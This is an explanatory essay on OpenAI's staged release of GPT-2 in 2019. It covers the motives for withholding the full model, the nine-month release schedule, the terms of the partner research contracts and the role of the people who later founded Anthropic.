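# The Staged Release of GPT-2 in 2019 and What It Shows About How Anthropic's Future Founders Approached Releasing Models

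## GPT-2, OpenAI in 2019, and the people who later founded Anthropic

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and then released successively larger versions until the full model came out in November. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with four other former colleagues. Anthropic now develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals, so the GPT-2 release has become an early, publicly documented example of how some of its founders helped decide whether to release a model.

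### What GPT-2 was

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. During training, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The final values of the parameters are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it.

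In Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, the idea takes the form of a product. The probability of a whole text is

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one symbol given all the symbols before it. In GPT-2 the symbols are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257, and the model can take account of up to 1,024 of them at a time. A model that supplies these factors can also write. It draws a next symbol according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and draws again.

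OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers collected links posted on Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 had nearly the same design as GPT, which OpenAI had released in June 2018, but it had more than ten times the parameters and was trained on more than ten times the data.

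OpenAI also trained three smaller versions, which Radford and colleagues listed at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing report on the release, lists the same models at 124, 355 and 774 million. Larger models did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which people can do only after reading a good deal of the preceding text. The smallest model got 46 per cent right, the next two 55 and 60, and the full model 63, while humans score above 95.

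On practical tasks GPT-2 was weak. It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance on such tasks, without further training, "still far from use-able". What struck people was the prose. For one sample, a human wrote two sentences about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation began:

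> The scientist named the population, after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn.

GPT-2's unicorn story was nine paragraphs long and written like a news article. It included quotations from an invented biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, about the animals' dialect. The second sentence described the unicorns as having four horns.

Radford and colleagues labelled this sample as cherry-picked from ten tries, so it shows what GPT-2 could do on a good try. OpenAI was fairly open about typical results. On topics that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time, and on technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. The researchers had seen it repeat itself, change the subject without warning and describe fires burning under water. A success rate of one half is poor for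 a product but much better for someone who wants a stock of plausible text and is willing to discard the failures, which is one reason the figure could reassure some readers and worry others.

### The habit of publishing everything

Machine-learning researchers at the time normally published a paper together with the code and, for a model that others might want to build on, the weights. OpenAI had done this with GPT only eight months earlier. Publishing this way let other researchers check the results and start from a finished model instead of paying to train their own. They usually built on a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Solaiman and colleagues gave examples of what people built once they had some version of GPT-2. The company Grammarly used it to correct grammar, and Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool, drew on about two million files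 from the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI partly departed from the habit with GPT-2. It published the paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models.

Weights deserve the most attention because releasing them is the one step a developer cannot take back. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which at four bytes each make a file of roughly six gigabytes. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it, share it, and fine-tune it for purposes the developer would have refused. The developer does not see what they do with it and cannot stop them, and taking the file off the original website does not affect people who already have it.

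The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's own servers and users send it text over the internet. The developer can then monitor use and cut off a customer. But hosting protects the weights only as long as nobody leaks them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI. In 2022 Stability AI launched a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the launch.

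Withholding a harmless model is easier to correct than publishing a harmful one. A laboratory can release the withheld model a month later, which delays everyone who would have made good use of it by a month, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. This explains why a cautious developer would want to start with a small version, though it does not settle how long a laboratory should wait, or whether waiting achieves anything when other groups can train a similar model themselves.

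### OpenAI in early 2019

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. OpenAI (2020) later described its mission as achieving "general-purpose AI that is safe and reliable" and that benefits all humanity. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI already said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

It also had a policy team, which worked on the technology's effects on society and on relations with governments. That team played a substantial part in the GPT-2 release. The closing report has fifteen authors in descending order of contribution, and the first four, Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, all worked on policy. The researchers who had built the model come after them. During the release, the team also discussed it with other laboratories, with companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and with members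 of Congress.

OpenAI was also concerned about money, because training ever larger models was expensive and donations were unlikely to cover it. In March 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The timing of the GPT-2 decision matters when using it to infer later intentions, because OpenAI had nothing on sale in February 2019. OpenAI says its first commercial product was the API it launched in 2020 to offer access to GPT-3. It therefore lost goodwill among researchers and perhaps some free improvements from outsiders by holding back GPT-2, but no revenue or customers. Nobody at OpenAI had yet faced a release decision in which caution would have cost the company much money.

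### The three signatories

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, he ran its safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as they are trained on more data. He was research director when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and vice president of research by the time he left. He came to language models partly through safety work. His team had been training systems on human judgements of their behaviour, and he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The GPT-2 paper lists him and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research with him, as equal contributors.

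His younger sister Daniela Amodei joined in 2018 and became vice president of safety and policy after the GPT-2 announcement, which lists her without a title and misspells her first name as "Daniella". Of the three, she left the smallest public record on GPT-2.

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, had also joined OpenAI in 2016 and was its policy director in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes him as managing communications for the release. In testimony to Congress in June 2019, he presented the gradual release as a prototype for responsible norms.

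OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The New Indian Express attributes the break to disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, and dates the launch of Anthropic to four weeks later. The two accounts are compatible, though OpenAI's was a polite farewell to a departing employee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when he became head of public benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, a research unit that studies the effects of AI on society.

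### The other founders

Anthropic has seven founders. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, drawing on reports about the filing, names the other four as Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. None of these four signed the GPT-2 paper or announcement. Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish worked on GPT-3, the much larger model of 2020, and Brown was first author of its paper. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*, he had returned to OpenAI in 2018 to lead research engineering and left for good in 2021. Kaplan, a physicist, was a research consultant at OpenAI, and Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was on the technical staff. Benjamin Mann, second author of the GPT-3 paper, also went to Anthropic. Some accounts call him a founder, but he is not among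 the seven.

Author lists give a rough idea of who was involved in what:

| Founder | GPT-2 paper, February 2019 | Announcement, February 2019 | Interim update, May 2019 | Closing report, November 2019 | GPT-3 paper, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Daniela Amodei | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Jack Clark | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom Brown | no | no | no | no | yes |
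| Jared Kaplan | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Sam McCandlish | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Christopher Olah | no | no | no | no | no |

Only Clark put his name to the release policy at every stage. The Amodeis signed the original decision but none of the later statements. That is weak evidence about their views, since a research director can shape a decision without drafting the post about it. Still, "Anthropic's founders" is too broad a label for the people behind the GPT-2 release, because the documents don't link the other four founders to any part of it.

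Four of the seven people who signed the announcement did not go on to found Anthropic, so the original decision was not the future founders' alone. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". ChatGPT, the release people most often have in mind when they ask what the founders would have done, came out in November 2022, almost two years after they had left, and none of them had a say in it. It is therefore unclear how much one release decision from 2019 can tell us about how they would have handled later ones.

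## How the decision to withhold the full model was reached

OpenAI's staff had most of a year to think about GPT-2 before the public heard of it. The fullest account of that year is in Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share work that might be dangerous. Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the field between 2019 and 2021, including some who worked at OpenAI, to whom he gave pseudonyms. "Cameron" was a senior member of the laboratory, and "Robin" belonged to its policy team. Both were looking back on a decision that other researchers had already attacked, so they had some reason to make it sound more deliberate than it was. But Cameron described a good deal of confusion, which people usually leave out when they tidy up a story. Because of the pseudonyms, readers cannot attribute what either of them said to a particular signatory.

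### The idea of malicious use

In the mid-2010s, people who worried about advanced AI worried mostly about accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made famous a scenario in which a very capable system pursues a goal its makers never intended and causes a catastrophe. In 2016, Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine-learning researcher, objected on Quora that this left out a simpler danger. People have conflicting aims, and some of them will use a perfectly obedient system to hurt others. His post contains the earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found. Goodfellow's concern applied to GPT-2, while Bostrom's scenario hardly did, because the model only continued text.

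Miles Brundage and many co-authors, most of them academics at Oxford and Cambridge or OpenAI staff, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. They pointed out that many AI systems are dual-use, meaning that the same system serves harmless and harmful ends. Software that finds security holes helps both defenders and attackers of a network, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives. They also thought AI would spread fast because, although attackers might struggle to get hardware, researchers routinely published their code and others often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks.

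Brundage and his co-authors then asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication of a finding for security reasons. They left the question open and recommended further research. They also warned that limiting the spread of a development would probably be difficult even where it was desirable. When OpenAI was deciding whether to withhold GPT-2, the main practical objection was therefore already in print, in a paper that some of its own staff had co-written.

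The OpenAI Charter followed soon after, and in it OpenAI said it expected to publish less. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making that argument in public at the time. The statement was a forecast that didn't specify which research OpenAI would hold back, who would judge the risk or how long the research would be held back. One of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI told him that acting on publication norms was harder than talking about them.

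### A year of trying the model out

OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018, and many staff tried it as it improved. Cameron told Shevlane that almost all release decisions at OpenAI began with staff trying out a new system and discussing it. They asked one another whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", by analogy with AI-made videos that show real people saying things they never said. Most people, including Cameron, were unsure, and many became worried after reading some samples. Some told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee attributed the concern to misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections, and to the fact that GPT-2 often generated stories about things that were completely untrue.

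The midterms passed before OpenAI announced anything, and the model kept improving. Around December or January, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news on a laptop, including stories about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results on Slack and noted how many attempts each had taken, which for some was only one. Cameron thought these messages alarmed colleagues much more than anything before.

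Counting the attempts was a sensible precaution against cherry-picking, but the choice of topics also matters. Brexit and Miley Cyrus were both on OpenAI's list of subjects that GPT-2 handled relatively well, so the samples that alarmed people came from the topics where it was strongest. Fake articles on an obscure subject would have looked much worse. Still, these may be the right topics for testing disinformation, since propagandists mostly write about what is already in the news.

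The samples could not show whether text of this quality would do much harm in practice. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter marking five years since the release, Jack Clark (2024) conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each misuse it predicted. For example, it had done no experiment to support its warning that people could use the model to impersonate others online. He also thought the staff had pictured the wrong attacker when they asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Very few organisations, including intelligence agencies, had comparable skill and money, and most people who might misuse a language model needed something much easier to operate.

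Clark wrote that the staff were also alarmed by the stronger models they expected to get by simply making GPT-2 bigger. OpenAI had already begun its research on scaling laws, so they could see performance rising steadily from the smallest version to the largest. Outsiders who read the February samples couldn't see this trend and had only one odd, uneven text generator to judge.

### Google's post on Transformer-XL

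On 29 January 2019, researchers at Google published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a neural-network design related to the one behind GPT-2. They listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting possible applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read the post and concluded that Google was working on the same thing and would publish in the usual way. According to Shevlane, this pushed their thinking about the release further. Other people were about to start talking about machine-written text, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

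OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days later. The dates are consistent with the Google post having influenced OpenAI, but Cameron described it as one influence among several, and OpenAI's paper, which reports results on many tests, can't have been produced in two weeks. The post probably affected the timing and presentation more than the decision to withhold the full model.

Being first also mattered in practice, because OpenAI would have been withholding a model when anyone could download a similar one if Google had released a comparable text generator in February.

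Competition usually gives a developer a reason to release more, and sooner, but here it gave OpenAI a reason to announce its work sooner while releasing less. A laboratory worried only about misuse might have kept quiet, because an announcement tells everyone, including people with bad intentions, that such a model can be built. OpenAI instead published a paper explaining the network's design and how to assemble the training data, and a blog post with striking samples. That makes more sense if the staff wanted a public debate as well as a delay.

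### Misuse and symbolism

Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model both because of potential malicious use and because doing so was "a symbolic thing", a chance to take a stance and depart from the default. Robin also spoke of "some symbolism".

OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2 itself could be misused. In the announcement, it said it could imagine people using such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. Anyone can already do these things by hand, but with a language model, producing a thousand fake posts takes hardly more effort than producing one. Brundage stressed this on the day of the release, in a podcast he recorded with Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a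 hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He said that GPT-2 wrote coherent text at a superhuman rate and scale, and that such a system is easy to copy once somebody has trained it.

OpenAI gave one worked example of steering the model. Its researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then have it write reviews for a given star rating and type of product. This could help a seller post fake reviews, a more modest use than influencing an election.

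If concern about misuse had been OpenAI's only motive, it should have held the larger models back until it had evidence that they were safe enough, or until copies made elsewhere meant that withholding them no longer helped. OpenAI did cite considerations like these when it explained its next release, in May.

The symbolic motive was about later models. According to Shevlane, Cameron reasoned that progress was fast and getting faster. If laboratories did not begin to change their publication norms while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready to do it in five years, when it would be very important. GPT-2 therefore only had to be a plausible candidate for withholding, since a rehearsal can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be harmless. Cameron expected the rehearsal to be unpleasant for everyone involved. The weakness of this argument is that people remember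 false alarms, so if a laboratory rehearses on a harmless model, they may take its next warning less seriously.

Evidence from February 2019 suggests that the motive was there from the start, although Cameron was speaking in 2020, when it was convenient to have a justification that didn't require GPT-2 to be dangerous. On the podcast, Brundage pointed out that other researchers had withheld models and code before. He said OpenAI was new in giving misuse as its reason and explaining itself openly, which it did to establish an explicit norm among AI laboratories. In the announcement, right after admitting its doubts, OpenAI said that researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in certain areas. It cited the long debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity over what to publish, and hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study.

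On the podcast, Clark compared OpenAI to a manufacturer whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had. He said journalists thought the harms of AI were undercovered, so OpenAI would give them the subject and somebody to interview about it, and see whether a better discussion came out. He called this a hypothesis, which suggests he regarded press attention as part of the experiment. Clark did want publicity, as critics charge, but his stated purpose was to improve that discussion. Askell emphasized honesty. She said OpenAI was not comfortable releasing the model, so it had told people that and given its reasons, and they could disagree with it on that basis.

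Shevlane thinks the two motives combined. Staff were worried about the model and had no accepted way of handling it. They also had an idea about cautious publication that they hadn't yet had a chance to try. His account doesn't show which motive mattered more, and the people involved may not have known either.

He also points out that this kind of decision narrows the discussion of risk. To justify holding a model back, a laboratory has to identify something the model can do that is both dangerous and new. For example, language models can help a government sort through private messages, but existing systems such as Google's BERT could already classify text about as well as GPT-2. Withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have changed nothing, so OpenAI concentrated on the model's ability to write.

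Even in predicting text, GPT-2's lead varied by benchmark. Researchers measure this ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that actually follow. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 17.48 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous record was 18.3. On the smaller WikiText-2, it scored 18.34, against a previous record of 39.14. To a specialist, the WikiText-103 result looked like an ordinary step forward. The case for withholding the model rested instead on the impression made by the unicorn story, which readers saw as something that had not existed the year before.

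The two motives still affect how people judge the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had revisited GPT-2 in a post on safety, repeating that it had held the model back over malicious applications but now treating the concern as overblown. Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of rewriting its history. A lack of serious misuse counts against the decision if the purpose was to prevent misuse of GPT-2, but is much weaker evidence if the purpose was to practise careful release before it mattered. In that case, one would have to ask whether the practice changed how laboratories behaved afterwards.

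Clark, who had signed the post, later moved closer to the critics. In 2024 he wrote that a precautionary principle had defined the approach to GPT-2, meaning that OpenAI acted against a harm before it had proof that the harm would come. He still thought the staff had foreseen the right misuses, but he said they had been wrong about how soon these would arrive and how much they would matter. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and wrote that anyone who breaks a norm because of an imagined future should expect a backlash. That criticism also applies to the symbolic motive, since a gesture meant to win over other laboratories can put them off.

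### What OpenAI published and how it hedged

On 14 February OpenAI described its approach as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The comparison fits GPT-2 only loosely, because no repair could undo the ability of machines to write passable prose. A delay could at most give people time to become more sceptical of what they read online and give researchers time to build tools that detect generated text.

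The division between what OpenAI released and what it kept shows how much an outsider still had to do:

| Item | On 14 February 2019 | Consequence for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Published | Could learn the design, the results and how OpenAI chose its web pages |
| Smallest model | Published | Could run it and fine-tune it |
| Code for generating text | Published | Could produce samples from the smallest model |
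| Training data | Withheld | Had to collect similar pages |
| Training code | Withheld | Had to write it |
| Weights of the three larger models | Withheld | Had to pay to train equivalents |

Shevlane describes the code release slightly differently, writing that the public repository held some of what one would need for training. The two descriptions need not conflict, because the same code defines the network in both training and text generation. Under either description, a competent group would need time and money, but no secret method, to reproduce what OpenAI kept back.

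OpenAI also put the repository under the MIT licence, a common free software licence that allows almost anything, and asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to state clearly that the model had created their text. It did not define "responsibly", and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the request. Robin told him that OpenAI had considered using licences to tackle misuse, and that one drawback was that nobody can enforce them worldwide, for example against an authoritarian government.

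OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results and publish them. It claimed only that the strategy would mean fewer organisations could do so at first and would give the field more time to discuss the implications. It conceded that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. In the same post, it asked governments to consider monitoring the spread of AI systems and measuring how their abilities progressed. In 2024, Clark wrote that he had forgotten this request, but that it was the part of the post he remained confident about.

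In February, the signatories decided to withhold the three larger models, and OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It neither promised to release those models nor set out steps for doing so. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May. The gradual schedule that people now associate with GPT-2 came after the February decision, and a partly different group signed the post explaining it.

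### Who decided

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout the announcement and did not say who made the decision. Cameron described a decision that grew out of many conversations, with no vote or meeting that settled it. Clark also wrote "we" in his 2024 essay, though he called the essay part of a reckoning with his own role.

The signatures are the next best evidence. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, the first two names on the technical paper, signed first, followed by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. The order is neither alphabetical nor by rank, so it reveals little about influence, but the group includes the people who built the model, the heads of research and the policy team. OpenAI also thanked eleven people for comments on drafts, including Greg Brockman and John Schulman, two of its founders, and Tasha McCauley, a board member. So at least one board member read the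 text before publication. Others who commented were from outside OpenAI, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the law professor Ryan Calo and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford. Sam Altman, who became chief executive the following month, appears in neither list, though he may still have had a say.

Eight people signed the May update: Brundage, Radford, Wu, Clark, Askell, David Lansky, Danny Hernandez and David Luan. Sutskever and both Amodeis did not, which suggests that senior managers signed the original decision and left the follow-up to the people working on it.

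Clark's part is the easier of the two men's to establish. He explained the press strategy on the day in terms that suggest he had helped devise it, and he signed both posts. He and Dario Amodei had also co-written the 2018 report with Brundage, which raised the question of withholding research a year before GPT-2 made it a practical one. But Brundage, who did not go to Anthropic, has at least as good a claim to the idea as Clark. He was the first author of that report and the first signatory of the May update, and he has continued to defend the release since leaving OpenAI.

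Dario Amodei's influence on the model is clearer than his influence on its release. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that he joined forces with Radford, who gathered a larger and more varied set of training data while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively bigger models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that his aim was a model strong enough to discuss human values, which explains why he wanted GPT-2 built but not why he wanted it withheld.

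Hao comes closer to that question by describing an argument Amodei made inside OpenAI after GPT-2. Amodei argued, and Altman agreed, that OpenAI should scale language models as fast as possible, even though this might worsen the dangers it had warned about, and should not release the result immediately. Part of the aim was to increase OpenAI's lead over others. This is a third reason for withholding a model, distinct from both of Cameron's. The delay protects a period in which the laboratory is ahead and can work on safety, while it also builds the next model quickly. Whether Amodei already thought this way in February 2019 is uncertain, because Hao places the argument after the announcement, when the plan for GPT-3 was taking shape.

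The evidence therefore does not establish that Clark and Dario Amodei "led" the decision. Clark led the public side of it and shared the policy side with Brundage. Amodei was one of the two heads of research and signed the announcement, so he almost certainly could have objected with some effect, but there is no sign that he did. He may have argued for withholding GPT-2 harder than anyone, but no first-hand account of the discussions before February 2019 attributes a particular argument to him. The only evidence of Daniela Amodei's involvement is her signature on the announcement.

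## How the staged release worked, step by step

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only a further public discussion. In May, it defined staged release as releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each model and debate its effects before the next one came out.

OpenAI published one size of GPT-2 at a time and watched what people did with it, while a few outside research groups, which it called partners, tested the larger models it was still holding back. After about three months, OpenAI decided whether to publish the next size up. At each decision after May, it had evidence from both public use of the smaller model and the partners' tests of the larger ones.

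### Four models in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters (early figure in brackets) | What else OpenAI published | Reason OpenAI gave for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text | Researchers could experiment with a small model while fear of misuse kept the larger ones back |
| May | 355 million (345 million) | Text samples from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | Much less risk than the full model, and many groups could already train an equivalent |
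| August | 774 million (762 million) | First version of the report on the release, a template contract for sharing models | Little sign of misuse, useful applications, lessons from partners and other researchers |
| 5 November | 1,558 million (1,542 million) | A stronger detector, an updated report | Text barely more convincing than the 774 million model's, no strong evidence of misuse, a complete example for other laboratories |

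The exact date of the last step comes from a news story The Next Web published that day, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI later explained on GitHub that the parameter counts in its paper and early blog posts had been wrong "due to an error". The correction raised the smallest model's count by about 6 per cent and the largest model's by about 1 per cent. This made no difference to the release decisions, but it still confuses people who read articles from different months. The old labels survive in the file names of OpenAI's collection of samples, and OpenAI kept calling the full model "1.5B" after the correction.

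OpenAI released the models from smallest to largest because larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, and it wanted to use what it learned from the smaller ones when deciding about the larger. But the jumps in size were big, as the May model had nearly three times as many parameters as the February one, and each later model had about twice as many as the one before. If the danger grew smoothly with size, six months of harmless use of the smaller models would be good evidence about the next one. But if some dangerous ability appeared only in the full model, public use of the smaller models could not have revealed it, and OpenAI would have had to rely on its own tests and its partners'.

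The three-month gaps between releases followed no standard. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found that no standard existed in 2023 either, and that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### What OpenAI weighed in May

When OpenAI released what it then called the 345M model, it listed the factors it had considered. These included how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size of model, how much a human still had to do, and how likely others were to train and publish something similar and how soon. OpenAI also considered evidence of real use, experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe, proofs of concept, demand for beneficial uses, and advice from experts and other interested people.

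The 345M model was in the middle on ease of use, writing better than the 117M model but producing coherent text less reliably than the full version. Less coherent output also means more human work. A spammer whose model often writes nonsense has to pay somebody to read the drafts, and each discarded draft reduces the saving over human writers. Even the full GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and the 345M model presumably needed more.

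OpenAI said most about replication. It believed that many groups could already train a system about as capable as the 345M model, and said this had informed its decision. This is a reasonable argument, since withholding a model that others can easily make mostly inconveniences honest users. But the argument can only get stronger with time, because other groups keep getting better at training models whether or not anyone has learned that the withheld model is safe. A harmful model would eventually meet this criterion too. Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this in November, when they wrote that "security through obscurity" could no longer work because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, so motivated people could reproduce the rest.

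OpenAI's staff looked for evidence of real use by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, though less often by May. Governments and skilled criminals do not plan on public forums, so the list also included experts' inferences about activity nobody could see. The proof of concept, fine-tuning GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews to order, counted against release because anyone with the weights of the 345M model could try the same kind of fine-tuning. Demand counted in favour, as OpenAI said it had been excited by the many positive uses of the 117M model and hoped the larger one would bring more. OpenAI did not say what its expert advisers had recommended.

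Together, the factors favoured releasing the 345M model but didn't require it. OpenAI didn't rank them by importance and admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them. Its main claim about risk was that the 345M model was more dangerous than the 117M and substantially less dangerous than the 1.5B. That comparison didn't establish how much danger would have been too much. Someone could have accepted every factor and still held the model back, or released the 762M model at the same time.

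OpenAI also only partly controlled how easy GPT-2 was to use. In the same month, a developer named Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could type a sentence and have the newly released model continue it. Before that, running GPT-2 took some programming skill. Solaiman and colleagues later warned that simple interfaces of this kind could enable misuse by people who lacked the skill to use a model directly. Because other people can build such interfaces, a developer's estimate of how hard its model is to use can be out of date within weeks of release.

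### Samples from the withheld models

In May OpenAI also published text written by all four models, including the two it was withholding. The collection, on GitHub, has 500,000 training samples from each model, with smaller sets for testing. For half of the samples, the model chose from its whole vocabulary at every step. For the other half, OpenAI used top-k truncation, which limits each choice to the 40 most likely candidates and tends to make the text more coherent. OpenAI also included 250,000 of the human-written web documents it had collected for GPT-2.

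With both kinds of text, a researcher can train a classifier, a program that learns to tell them apart. OpenAI supplied a simple one as a starting point, which recognised the truncated samples noticeably better than the others. OpenAI also released samples from a full model it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, because it had found some evidence that fine-tuning helped text escape detection.

This was an easy way to let outsiders study the 1.5B model while OpenAI kept the weights. Anyone could look for stereotypes in the model's writing without signing a contract. But the samples were fixed, so researchers could not prompt the model to find out what it would write for someone who wanted propaganda about a particular election.

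### The partners and their contract

For that, a researcher had to become a partner. In May OpenAI began what it called partnership-based sharing, which meant giving selected outsiders the 762M and 1.5B models before the public had them. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, it was looking for academic institutions, non-profits and industry laboratories. OpenAI named four partners in August, and all of them were academic institutions in the United States:

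- Cornell University, which studied how readily people believe disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon, which was developing "bias probes", prompts designed to bring out a model's prejudices.
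- The University of Texas at Austin, which studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject.

According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the contract, a partner could use the model free of charge for internal research on language processing, and only for purposes set out in an annex written for that partner. The partner could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially, and it needed permission to publish anything derived from it. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

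The terms on publication matter most for the partners' independence. A partner had to send OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, which gave the partners some protection because it could not block a paper for being embarrassing. But OpenAI wrote the terms of access, and a researcher who hoped to test its next model had a reason not to dispute what counted as a safety ground. Five of the fifteen authors on OpenAI's closing report also came from the Cornell and Middlebury projects, so people outside OpenAI helped write its account of why the release had been reasonable.

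OpenAI gave some partners the model itself under the agreement. It also offered a "secure sampling interface", through which a researcher sends in a prompt and gets text back, without having a file that could leak. Someone who has the weights can also read off the probability the model assigns to every word, examine its internal workings, and fine-tune it. Cornell could use either kind of access to produce the articles it showed survey participants. The safer interface would have ruled out Middlebury's study, the one that came closest to a real attack, because the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing.

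### Where the procedure was weak

OpenAI never published a threshold for stopping the release. In May it had promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark. In the closing report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called on AI researchers to develop principled frameworks for it. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could plausibly change that plan. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether one spam operation would have been enough, or whether it would have taken something on the scale of an election campaign.

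The evidence OpenAI published at the August and November stages was mixed. In August, it drew three lessons from the previous six months: laboratories could coordinate, though with difficulty; people found GPT-2's text convincing; and detecting that text was hard. The last two were reasons for caution, and OpenAI said the results on persuasion had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It released the 774M model in the same post. In November, OpenAI reported Middlebury's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and released the full model anyway. It may have had a good reason, such as that the finding showed misuse was possible, while OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that it was happening. Without a threshold, though, an outsider can't tell whether the evidence was too weak to stop the release or OpenAI would have gone ahead regardless.

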